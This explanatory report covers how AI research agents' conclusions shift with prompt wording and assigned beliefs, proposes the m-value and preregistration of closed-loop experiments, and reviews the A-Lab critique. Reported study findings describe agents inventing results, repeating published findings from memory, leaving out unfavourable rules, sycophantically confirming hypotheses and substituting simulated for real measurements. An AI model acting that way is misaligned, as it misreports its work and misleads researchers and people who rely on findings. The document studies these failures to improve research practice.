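Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The three datasets covered red cards in football, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but chose its own method. The instructions came in five versions. One was neutral, one called the hypothesis plausible, and one called it implausible. The other two encouraged the agent to look for supporting results, one much more strongly than the other.

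Encouragement to search made a large difference, while calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest one. Between the sceptical version and the strongest encouragement, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 in the programming trial.

A separate model, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, audited every run using the full transcript and passed 67%. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs with neutral or mildly slanted instructions, but more than half of those with encouragement to search. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences in the conclusions but did not remove them. In pilot runs, some agents also reported invented results or repeated the published findings from memory instead of analysing the data.

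The audit could assess only the choices it identified. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) point out in *ForkSCOPE* that about a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions recovered in Bertran's study did not fit the fixed list of categories. They also describe "silent decisions", which appear in an agent's code but not in its written report. For instance, an agent might drop unusual values in one line of code and not report it.

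An agent can also reach a different verdict from the same statistical analysis. In a study published in June 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex each repeat an open-ended analysis 20 times. Vaughan reports in *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) that wording that invited confirmation raised the share of verdicts supporting the hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The statistical analysis stayed the same, but the agents left out rules that would have counted against the hypothesis.

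On the benchmark, a similar prompt raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible results from 62% to 74%, but its detection of irreproducible results fell from 90% to 60%. Codex had become more likely to call a result reproducible, whether or not it was. Someone who approves agents' reports should therefore compare the written conclusion with the numbers, even if the code is sound.

### Opposing beliefs and the same data

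In a study published in July 2026, Miao and colleagues found that agents could reach opposing conclusions without being asked for a particular result. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a short statement of a belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. The study covered four questions: the effect of immigration on attitudes to the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight.

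For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received its opposite. Every agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, keeping the results of earlier rounds, and then chose one of the 100 as its final result.

The immigration question allowed a comparison with people, because 42 research teams with known views had already analysed the same survey data. Teams that favoured immigration reported more positive effects on welfare support than teams that opposed it. Their estimates of the change in support for each percentage point of immigration differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The corresponding gap between the agents was 2.0 percentage points, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. The agents differed much more than the human teams in statistical significance, with a gap in z-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) of 5.7, compared with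 0.6 for the human teams.

Part of this disagreement could have come from real but complicated patterns in the data. Miao and colleagues therefore shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. The agents still disagreed in the direction of their assigned beliefs, with a gap of 0.008, or 40% of the gap on the real data.

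The logs show that in the first round, agents with opposing beliefs produced nearly the same results on all four questions. The difference grew over the ten rounds, and the final choice widened it further. For example, two agents found almost the same small negative effect with a simple model. The one with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and tried a model that adjusted for them.

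Measures of how many immigrants live in a country tended to give negative results, while measures of how many arrive each year tended to give positive ones. The odds of using annual arrivals were about twice as high for agents with the pro-immigration belief. Both kinds of measure are defensible, which made the bias hard to spot.

A different AI system, Codex with GPT-5.4, reviewed the 160 final analyses and found no major error in 137 (86%). The gaps above include only those 137. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%). These reviewers often disagreed, scoring only 0.30 for agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also saw only a summary about as detailed as a published paper, so they could not see the other 99 models.

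Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A person who wanted a particular conclusion could buy dozens of respectable analyses for less than $100 and publish the one that best supported it. AI agents already produce research on a large scale. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) links to an examination of 651 policy papers that agents at the Social Catalyst Lab wrote without human guidance.

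These results seem to conflict with Bertran's finding that mild slants have little effect. Differences in study design probably explain much of this. Miao's agents had to fit 100 models and pick one, whereas Bertran's did not have to search at all. Miao's agents also hardly differed in the first round, before they had seen any results. If this explanation is right, a belief is fairly harmless in an agent that runs one analysis but much less so in one that keeps looking, as the software in a closed-loop campaign must.

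The study also doesn't show how often agents search on their own initiative, because the researchers required them to search. The researchers also assigned the agents' beliefs, and an agent told that it holds a view may partly be playing a role. But real use can involve similar conditions, since users often reveal what they hope to find and many research systems have a search built in.

### The m-value

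Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, that shows how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could reasonably have run. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers other data that chance might have produced. The m-value keeps the data fixed and considers other analyses:

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ t, share with a result ≥ t)

Here t is the reported result. Suppose an agent reports that an additive raises yield by 12%, and 30 of 2,000 acceptable analyses of the same data give an increase of 12% or more. The smaller share is 1.5%, and m is twice that, or 0.03. The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value. If the agent had picked its analysis at random from the 2,000, an m-value of 0.03 or less would occur about 3% of the time.

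Miao and colleagues estimate the shares with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap, in which agents with opposing and neutral beliefs analyse the data and log every model they fit. For the immigration question, it produced about 6,000 analyses for roughly $100, and 4,392 passed review. The results ranged from a clearly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. The middle 95% of estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method added more uncertainty than sampling did.

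They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If the teams had chosen analyses at random from the agents' set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by people. We would also see this if people simply had different habits from language models, and about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had tried. A second set of agents, built on Codex, ranked the human results in nearly the same order, but two language models may share habits.

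The m-value also can't show whether a result is true. Suppose the outer wells on every plate dry out and give low yields, and only one analysis in a hundred corrects for this. The corrected estimate may be the most extreme, with an m-value of 0.02, while the uncorrected ones look typical. A low m-value is a good reason to ask why the analyst chose that method, but the choice may be justified. A high m-value doesn't rule out a fault in the data, because the fault would affect every analysis.

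An m-value depends on the agents, beliefs and instructions used to produce the comparison set, and on which analyses the reviewers accepted. A laboratory that reports an m-value should publish these details, but an updated model may still produce a different value.

### Where agents agree

Other results are more favourable to agents. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, asked 150 Claude Code agents to test six hypotheses about a large US investment fund, using ten years of trading records. Of these, 100 ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 ran Claude Opus 4.6. Gao and Xiao isolated the agents from one another because a trial run had shown that agents could read each other's files.

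When the instructions defined the quantity precisely, the agents sometimes agreed closely. All 150 found that the quoted spread, the difference between the best buying and selling prices, had fallen, and the middle half of their estimates spanned less than half a percentage point a year. Asked whether trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of nearly 5%. Both results were correct for the measure used. Precise definitions did not always produce agreement, since estimates of another defined quantity, the realised spread, varied considerably.

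The agents also used a narrower range of methods than people do. They all fitted a straight-line trend, while 164 human teams in an earlier study of the same kind had used several approaches. To measure market efficiency, all the Opus agents chose one statistic and 87% of the Sonnet agents chose another. A laboratory that used only Opus would have seen complete agreement on a disputable choice, so agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

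Peer review by other AI agents did not reduce the spread of results. Showing the agents the five highest-rated papers reduced it by 80% to 99% where they settled on the same measure, though the spread grew for two of the hypotheses. Gao and Xiao describe the convergence as imitation, because 62 of 87 Sonnet agents switched to the statistic in the papers they had just read. The spread of the human teams' results also fell after feedback, by 47% over four stages.

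Agents are not clearly worse than people at this kind of work. When 29 human teams analysed the football data that Bertran and colleagues later used, 20 found significant evidence of bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented method of one of those teams and let them depart from it where they saw a reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure. In both studies, instructions that settled the main choices in advance left the agents much less room to disagree.

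### Applying the findings to physical laboratories

All of these experiments used stored data or machine-learning tasks. None of the agents did physical laboratory work, so we can only infer how the results apply to a closed-loop laboratory. That inference is stronger for some parts of the work than for others.

These findings apply most strongly to the analysis of finished measurements. Once a plate reader has produced its data, an agent can exclude wells, choose controls and compare groups as easily as it can analyse a survey. The data from a campaign like the one at Ginkgo would allow thousands of defensible comparisons between ingredients. Claims about why a recipe works should be most at risk, because they leave more choices open than claims about a quantity defined in advance, such as the brightness of a crystal.

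The inference is weaker for the experiments themselves. An extra reaction takes more time and material than an extra line of code, which limits how many an agent can try. Instruments can also keep their own records. If the agent can't edit them, someone could compare them with its report and discover whether it had replaced real measurements with simulated ones, as Luo's systems did with their datasets. A laboratory can also check a surprising claim by testing new samples, which isn't possible in a study of 30 years of immigration.

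But physical experiments also involve choices that these studies could not test. Pumps block, plates dry out and sensors drift, so an agent will sometimes have a good reason to discard a reading and repeat the experiment. If it looks for faults only when a result is disappointing, the remaining data will be biased even if every discarded reading had a real fault. An auditor would have to check how often the agent looked for faults after good results as well as disappointing ones.

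A laboratory could test this directly with a physical version of Miao's shuffled data. Staff would fill several bottles with the same harmless liquid, label them as different additives, and ask the agent to find out which one improves the yield. Any difference it reported would be false. Running the test with both neutral and hopeful instructions would show whether the wording affected which readings the agent discarded, how long it searched, and whether it called its chosen additive a lead or a finding.

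## Running a confirmation that counts

A result that an optimiser or an AI research agent finds by searching is at first only a lead. To test it, a laboratory needs a confirmation run, which is a new experiment with the claim and the whole plan fixed beforehand. Many leads will fail this test. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. The original studies reported significant results in 97% of cases, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large.

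### Freezing the search and writing the plan

The laboratory first ends the search, or saves a dated copy of the results and lets the search continue separately. From then on, nothing further from the search may influence the confirmation. A better recipe found a week later needs its own confirmation run.

Someone then writes the claim in a form that the data could contradict. In the earlier example, a laboratory measured 100 recipes once each, with a noise standard deviation of 5. The recipes had an average yield of 50, and the best reading was 64.6. Call that recipe 57, and suppose that the laboratory's standard recipe truly yields 50. "Recipe 57 is very promising" can't fail, but "recipe 57 has a higher mean yield than the standard recipe" can. The plan might look like this:

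| Part of the plan | Entry for recipe 57 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Recipe 57 has a higher mean yield than the standard recipe |
| Protocol | Exact amounts, settings and software versions; new batches of reagents; a separate preparation for each measurement |
| Sample size | 36 measurements of each recipe |
| Controls and order | Both recipes, blank wells and a reference sample on every plate, in positions drawn at random |
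| Exclusions | Replace a well only if the dispenser logged less than 95% of the intended volume |
| Analysis | Difference in means with a 95% confidence interval; two-sided t-test at the 5% level |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 72 valid measurements, with no look at the yields before then |
| Report | Publish the result within 30 days, whatever it is |

The exclusion rule relies on the dispenser's log, so nobody can use it to remove wells because their yields are disappointing. The team should finish the analysis code and test it on made-up data beforehand.

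A statistician should also check that the analysis suits the data, particularly if an agent wrote it. *Training LLM Agents for Reliable Hypothesis Testing* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine and found that they often drew wrong conclusions from code that ran correctly. In one task, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values in cancer data but still used a method that those values could dominate. It reported a strong association, but a rank-based test found none.

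Finally, the laboratory preregisters the plan by depositing a dated, unalterable record of it before the data exist. Public registries such as OSF let researchers keep a plan private for a limited period, so a company needn't reveal its recipe at once. Vaccaro recommends including the history of earlier trials. Here, the laboratory would state that recipe 57 had the highest of 100 single readings.

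### Who may unlock the plan

Some plans will need changes, for example because a supplier discontinues a reagent. The person who can unlock the plan should understand the experiment but gain nothing from its success, such as a statistician in another group or a quality manager. The project leader and the AI agent should have read-only access.

A request to unlock the plan should give the reason and list everyone who has seen any of the results. If nobody has seen the yields, the custodian can approve an amendment and register it with a new date. If somebody has, the report must still include the original analysis, and the changed version counts as exploratory. Anyone may stop the machines for safety without permission, but stopping them does not unlock the plan.

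The custodian can also hold the key that links the labels "A" and "B" to the two recipes. Staff and software then have to decide about a suspicious well without knowing which recipe is in it.

### How many measurements to make

The number depends on how large a difference the laboratory expects. For two recipes measured equally often, a standard formula is

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here n is the number of measurements of each recipe, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and d is the true difference the run should be able to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of a significant result if the true difference is d. For 90% power, z₂ is 1.28.

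With σ = 5, the top of the fraction comes to about 525. Recipe 57 appeared to beat the average by 14.6 points, but because of the winner's curse its expected true gain is only 3.9. The choice between these two figures makes a huge difference to the plan:

| Gain used for planning | Measurements of each recipe | Chance of detecting a true gain of 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 14.6 | 3 | 16% |
| 7.3 | 10 | 41% |
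| 3.9 | 35 | 90% |
| 2.0 | 132 | Over 99% |

A laboratory that believed the original reading would measure each recipe three times, probably get a non-significant result, and might drop a recipe that is better than its standard one. With only three measurements of each, the difference has to exceed 8 points to be significant, so even a successful run would overstate the true gain at least twofold.

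The formula assumes that the measurements are independent, that there is only one analysis, and that the noise is known, follows a bell curve and is the same for both recipes. In practice, a t-test estimates the noise from the run itself, which raises the number of measurements needed from 35 to about 36 and lowers the power with three measurements from 16% to about 12%.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If a robot makes recipe 57 once and measures it 36 times, the measurements show how precise the instrument is but not how much the yield varies between preparations. More repeats also won't remove an error that all the measurements share.

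The figure of 3.9 is an average over the recipes that might have produced such a reading. Their true gains have a standard deviation of about 2.6, so some would be 6 and others 1. Allowing for this spread, the run of 36 has about a 70% chance of success, not 90%. A larger run would raise that chance, but only to about 93%, because there is a 7% chance that recipe 57 is no better than the standard one. It is often better to set d to the smallest gain worth having.

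### Collecting the data and reading the result

Random order protects the comparison against anything that changes during the run. If the machines made all the standard samples in the morning and all the recipe 57 samples in the afternoon, an instrument that warmed up during the day could create a difference or hide one. Randomizing takes almost no extra effort in a closed-loop laboratory, since software can shuffle the sequence and robots carry it out.

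With 36 measurements of each recipe, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 points on either side of the observed difference. If that difference is 3.2 points, the interval runs from 0.9 to 5.5, which supports the claim. The laboratory should then report a gain of 3.2 points and leave the original reading of 64.6 out of the average, because it was selected partly by luck.

If the difference is 1.5 instead, the interval runs from −0.8 to 3.8. This result neither confirms the claim nor shows that the recipes are equal. It rules out a gain close to 14.6, but a useful gain of 3 remains possible. The laboratory should publish this result too, since others may be considering the same recipe.

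It may also try again with a new plan if it reports both attempts. When a recipe is no better, each run still has a 2.5% chance of a false success in its favour. Someone who repeats the run until it succeeds, and publishes only that success, has a 22% chance of getting a false success within ten attempts.

### Alternatives to a single fixed run

A fixed run on new samples is the easiest kind of confirmation to explain and to get right. But some data can't be collected again, and some experiments are too slow or expensive to continue once the answer is clear.

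When the laboratory can't collect new data, as with decades of survey records, it can reserve part of the data before the search begins and use it once at the end. Suppose it had measured each of the 100 recipes twice, chosen the winner from the first readings and kept the second ones hidden. The winner's second reading would average 53.9, its expected true yield. This leaves less data for the search, and the agent must have no access to the reserved part. Dwork and colleagues designed a "reusable holdout" that can answer many more questions, though still a limited number. It reveals a figure from the reserved data only when that figure differs noticeably from the one in the open data, and it adds random noise.

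Planned looks at the data allow a test to stop early, which suits slow or costly experiments. Pocock's method uses a threshold of 0.0158 at each of five looks and raises the maximum number of measurements of each recipe from 36 to about 44. O'Brien and Fleming's method requires extremely strong evidence at the early looks and relaxes the threshold to about 0.041 at the last, so the maximum rises only to about 37. Stopping early saves little time when experiments are quick. At PoLARIS's pace of one measurement every six minutes, all 72 would take about seven hours.

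If the laboratory wants to look after every result, it can use e-values, which measure evidence as the winnings from a bet against the hypothesis of no improvement. An e-value is never negative, and if that hypothesis is true, its average is at most 1. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler who starts with 1 unit, never goes into debt and has no bets in their favour is unlikely ever to become rich:

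P(the capital ever reaches 1/a) ≤ a

For a = 0.05, the capital has to reach 20, and this limit holds however often anyone looks.

Suppose the machines make recipe 57 and the standard recipe in pairs, and the laboratory bets half its current capital on each pair that recipe 57 will have the higher yield. A win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the recipes are equally good, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. Starting from 1, the capital is 2.5 after four wins in five pairs and 6.4 after eight wins in ten. After eleven wins in thirteen it is 21.6, so the laboratory can stop and reject the hypothesis of no improvement.

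This freedom can require more pairs. A more efficient bet would use the size of each difference as well as its direction. By a rough calculation, with a threshold of 40 to match the fixed run's 2.5% chance of a false success, this bet would need about 26 pairs on average if the true gain is 3.9. But to match the fixed run's 90% chance of success, the laboratory must be willing to continue to about 50 pairs, compared with 36 in the fixed run.

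E-values suit evidence that builds up over several campaigns, because a laboratory can multiply the e-values from independent experiments. It must fix each bet before it sees the result, and it can't abandon a losing series and start again with 1 unit. The yield measured when an experiment stops also tends to be too high, so the laboratory needs to report an interval designed for continuous monitoring.

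Hierarchical models correct extreme readings without new experiments by pulling them towards the average, as in the calculation that reduced the winner's 64.6 to 53.9. A second reading of every recipe would raise the shrinkage factor from 26% to 42%, so the model would correct the readings less.

These models are good for deciding which recipes to confirm and what gain to plan for, but they are weaker as final evidence for a claim because their estimates depend on the assumed distribution.

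### What adaptive clinical trials allow

Drug regulators have long experience with confirmatory experiments that can change in response to interim results. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and the drug industry, has drafted principles for such experiments. The draft, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), defines an adaptive trial as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on interim data. The protocol must describe the possible changes before the trial starts, so a change that someone first proposes after a surprising interim result falls outside the definition.

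Within those limits, a trial can stop early, change its sample size, concentrate on one group of patients, drop a treatment or change how many patients receive each treatment. The analysis has to allow for any such change. For example, if researchers adjust the sample size based on the interim effect but analyse the trial as though they hadn't, the false-positive rate can more than double.

According to the draft, the winner's curse affects the chosen treatment even if researchers pick it using a different measurement that predicts the one they care about. A closed-loop laboratory therefore can't avoid the winner's curse by searching with a quick proxy, such as fluorescence, and reporting the protein yield from the same samples.

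Adjusting the sample size for noise is safer than adjusting it for the effect. Software can estimate the noise without knowing which recipe produced each reading. If the sample size depends on the interim effect, anyone who knows the rule may be able to infer the effect from the new size. The draft proposes allowing only a few possible sizes, so that many different effects lead to the same size.

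Only people independent of a trial and its sponsor should see interim results broken down by treatment. In a laboratory, the custodian of the plan could review these results. A separate program could also review them if it passed the optimiser only the permitted instruction, such as "continue" or "stop".

E20 doesn't treat adaptation as a substitute for exploratory work. Sponsors should normally limit the number and complexity of changes at the confirmatory stage, and should already have tested a proper range of doses. A trial that starts with two well-supported doses, drops one halfway and confirms the other fits this model, unlike a campaign that generates a new recipe after every reading.

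Industry reaction to the draft is mixed. RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20* quotes one comment that many of the draft's considerations apply equally to conventional trials. ACRO, an association of contract research organisations, welcomed the draft because the lack of an international guideline had held back adaptive trials.

The ICH Assembly endorsed the E20 draft for consultation on 25 June 2025. The guideline it finalised at its June 2026 meeting was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. The next meeting was due on 17 and 18 November 2026, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that ICH announced the adoption of a stability testing guideline the day after. Anyone planning to rely on E20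 should check whether the November meeting also finalised it, because the draft doesn't replace regional guidance.

### Preregistering the loop itself

A laboratory can preregister a closed loop by registering the rule that generates its experiments. This answers the common objection that the experiments don't exist until earlier results arrive. The registration can include the optimiser's code and version, the starting data, the approved limits, the random seeds, the stopping rule and the final analysis. The rule then determines what the software will do after any possible series of results.

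Vaccaro proposes the same idea for staged experiments, borrowing from journals that review a study's plan before its results exist. Researchers can adapt the experiment to the data if they have already registered how they will do so. In her example, they register that they will give an AI model more text to work with if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and switch to harder questions if it is above 90%.

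Anything that changes the registered rule then counts as a deviation, including an update to the AI model, a new reagent suggested by staff, or a person's decision to skip an unpromising region. A repair doesn't have to count as a deviation if the plan specifies who may make one and which samples to repeat afterwards. Vaccaro accepts deviations that researchers disclose and justify. But if a campaign had as many changes between rounds as the GPT-5 one, little of the plan would still apply.

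A provider can also change a language model's behaviour without changing its name. Vaccaro recommends registering the exact version and access date and archiving all inputs and outputs. A laboratory that runs an open model on its own computers can freeze it completely.

Registering the rule doesn't remove the winner's curse. An optimiser can follow its registered rule and still pick a recipe with a lucky reading. The registered procedure therefore needs a final stage with fresh data. For the 100 recipes, the procedure could be to measure each recipe once, take the one with the highest reading, make 36 new samples of it and 36 of the standard recipe, and analyse only those 72. The laboratory could run this sequence overnight without people, and the last stage would still be a proper confirmation.

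### The proposal to preregister experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro argues that preregistration should become standard in a different kind of research, behavioural experiments in which language models take the place of human participants. Her template covers the exact model, prompts and settings, the rules for retries and unusable answers, and the number of versions researchers tried beforehand.

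To demonstrate the need, she tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse effect. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because cost no longer limits how many versions people try. Her argument is stronger for AI research agents that analyse stored data than for physical laboratories, where experiments are rarely that cheap.

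Researchers could also search first and register the winning version afterwards. Her template asks them to disclose pilot work and confirm that data collection has not started. She acknowledges that dishonest researchers can still lie, but they would have to make a specific false statement that someone might later disprove.

### Waiting for the next language model

Preregistration depends on the data not existing yet, which is a problem when a language model produces the data. If a laboratory uses a language model to judge whether microscope images show good crystals, for instance, the images and the model are both available from the start. Someone could try many prompts, keep the one that gave the desired answer, and only then register it.

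Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it with precise criteria for eligible future models, and run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers can't tune their prompts to that model because it doesn't exist when they register the procedure.

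The team tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available, as written by people or by AI. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the later day should have fewer about half the time. The team ran 20 models from four companies in 11 configurations that differed in prompt wording, randomness settings and whether items came singly or in batches.

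A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or, for the diaries, chose the later day at least 53% of the time. The mitigation rate is the share of these hacks that failed on the next model released. It was 73.9% for the reviews (17 of 23, 95% confidence interval 54% to 88%) and 72.7% for the diaries (32 of 44, 95% confidence interval 58% to 84%).

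Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and registered the study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the last model before the registration failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly 100%.

These rates need a baseline, because most configurations never produced a false effect. Based on the paper's usable results, a diary configuration picked at random would have failed to produce one about 75% of the time, close to the 73% failure rate for configurations that had just worked on another model. For the reviews, a random configuration would have failed 88% of the time, so hacks carried over between models about twice as often as chance would suggest.

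Many of the diary "hacks" were probably noise. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach the 53% threshold in about three runs out of ten. Thomas and colleagues chose this low threshold to make small shifts visible, but they note that statistical significance would require 59%, which only two of the 44 hacks reached. The mitigation rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the protocol would block a strong manipulation that works on many models.

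The protocol helps mainly by allowing only one attempt. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration, so a researcher who waited and searched again would often have succeeded. When the team added real effects to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did. The wait is also short, averaging 14.5 days from a randomly chosen date to the next release.

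The study covers two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each and includes no laboratory experiments. Mitigation was less reliable when all the models came from one company, though it stayed at 50% or above. A physical laboratory could apply the same principle by registering its plan first, then confirming the recipe on a batch of reagents made afterward.

### Cost and when to skip confirmation

The search in the example took 100 measurements, and its confirmation takes 72. That is little extra work for a laboratory that searches thousands of recipes, though it may seem a lot for one recipe. The burden is much greater when each sample takes a month to age, or when the laboratory wants to confirm a list of findings.

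Even drug regulators don't demand the same evidence in every case. The FDA traditionally interpreted US law as requiring two good trials, but since 1997 the law has expressly allowed approval based on one trial and other confirmatory evidence. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance For Drugs* (2026) reports that the latest draft guidance keeps this option without making a single trial the default.

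A laboratory can estimate whether confirmation is worthwhile by comparing its cost with the average loss it could prevent. Suppose confirming recipe 57 costs $5,000, and switching production to it costs $20,000, which the company would lose if the recipe turned out to be no better. The chance of that is 7%, so confirmation could save at most $1,400 on average, and the company might as well switch and monitor the yield. If switching cost $200,000, confirmation could save up to $14,000 on average and would be worthwhile.

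The answer also depends on what counts as a mistake. If the switch pays off only when the gain is more than 3 points, the chance of a bad decision rises to more than a third. Confirmation could then save over $7,000 on average even when switching costs only $20,000.

Confirmation is usually unnecessary when the result only guides the next experiment, or when a failure would waste few resources, harm no one and be noticed quickly. It also adds little when the effect is much larger than the noise, as with the best oxidant in the Toronto campaign, though a few repeats are still sensible. A laboratory shouldn't skip confirmation if other people will rely on the result for safety, treatment or a large investment, because they would suffer the consequences of a mistake. A laboratory that does skip it should describe the result as exploratory and report how many candidates it searched.

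## Checking what was made and whether it is new

A confirmation run protects a claim against luck, but not against an error that is the same every time. Suppose a laboratory judges yields by how brightly a protein glows, and recipe 57 is really no better than the standard recipe. One of its ingredients, however, makes the protein glow more strongly, which adds 4 points to every reading. Each reading is then

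true yield + 4 + random noise

Averaging many readings reduces the noise but does not reduce the 4 points. With 36 measurements of each recipe and a noise standard deviation of 5, the run has about a 92% chance of falsely "confirming" that recipe 57 is better. With 100 measurements of each, the chance rises to over 99.9%.

This kind of error is called systematic, and software that interprets measurements can make it too. If a program misidentifies a known mineral as a new compound, it will probably do so again with a fresh sample. The best-documented case in a closed-loop laboratory comes from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders.

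### How the A-Lab made and identified its powders

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The team drew the targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. They took entries that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly so and that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of experimentally known structures. They removed compositions listed in a handbook of inorganic substances or in a dataset of recipes that software had extracted from over 24,000 papers. Of the remaining 432 candidates, 146 were predicted to be stable in air, and the team chose 58 whose ingredients were readily available.

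For each target, one model proposed up to five recipes adapted from those for similar materials in the literature, and another suggested a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the ingredients, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up half of the product or less, an active-learning program identified which intermediate compounds had formed and searched for ingredients that would avoid the unhelpful ones.

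The measurement was powder X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. For X-rays of wavelength λ and layers a distance d apart, there can be a peak at the angle θ that satisfies

λ = 2d sin θ

The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers of atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. A mixture's pattern combines the peaks of all its compounds, so different sets of compounds can sometimes explain the same pattern.

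A neural network proposed which compounds were present. The team had no measured patterns for the targets, so it simulated them from the computed structures. A second program carried out a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. According to the supplement to Szymanski and colleagues' paper, the team trained this second program on only eight patterns of a single compound and evaluated it on three mixtures of two simple powders.

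### The critique

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton University and University College London, re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They admired the robotics and the choice of recipes but concluded that none of the materials was new when the paper came out. They looked at 43 products, the original 41 and two more that staff had obtained by reheating failed samples. In 36 of these, the target supposedly made up more than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36:

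| Error | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern too poorly to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

The most common error, which affected two thirds of the products, involves disorder. Each element in an ordered crystal has its own positions, while in a disordered crystal two elements share the same positions at random. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the calculations behind it can't represent a position that is, say, three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel. A disordered material that chemists have known for decades can therefore appear in the database as an ordered material that nobody has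 made.

Mg3NiO4, one of the two products that staff made by hand, shows how X-ray diffraction can distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, with the two metals scattered at random. The predicted compound keeps the metals in separate positions, which would add a peak from layers 4.203 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For the usual copper X-ray source, with a wavelength of 1.541 ångströms, sin θ is 1.541/(2 × 4.203), or 0.183, so θ is about 10.6°. Diffraction patterns are plotted against 2θ, so the peak should appear near 21.1°, but the measured pattern has no peak there.

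The powder's spacing of 4.203 ångströms matches the ordinary mixture. The spacing is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so 4.203 implies that about 26% of the metal atoms are nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. The powder had the intended composition but not the arrangement of atoms that would have made it new.

Other cases are harder to settle. Five of the products contain lead and antimony and are related to the pigment Naples yellow. Chemists described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. In some of them, the elements that might be ordered scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions give nearly the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues prefer the known, disordered version because nothing in the data suggests otherwise. That is the right burden of proof for a claim of novelty, but it doesn't rule out the ordered version.

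The critics also worked from inferior data, which they reconstructed by digitising the published plots. They acknowledge that their own fits are not definitive.

### The correction

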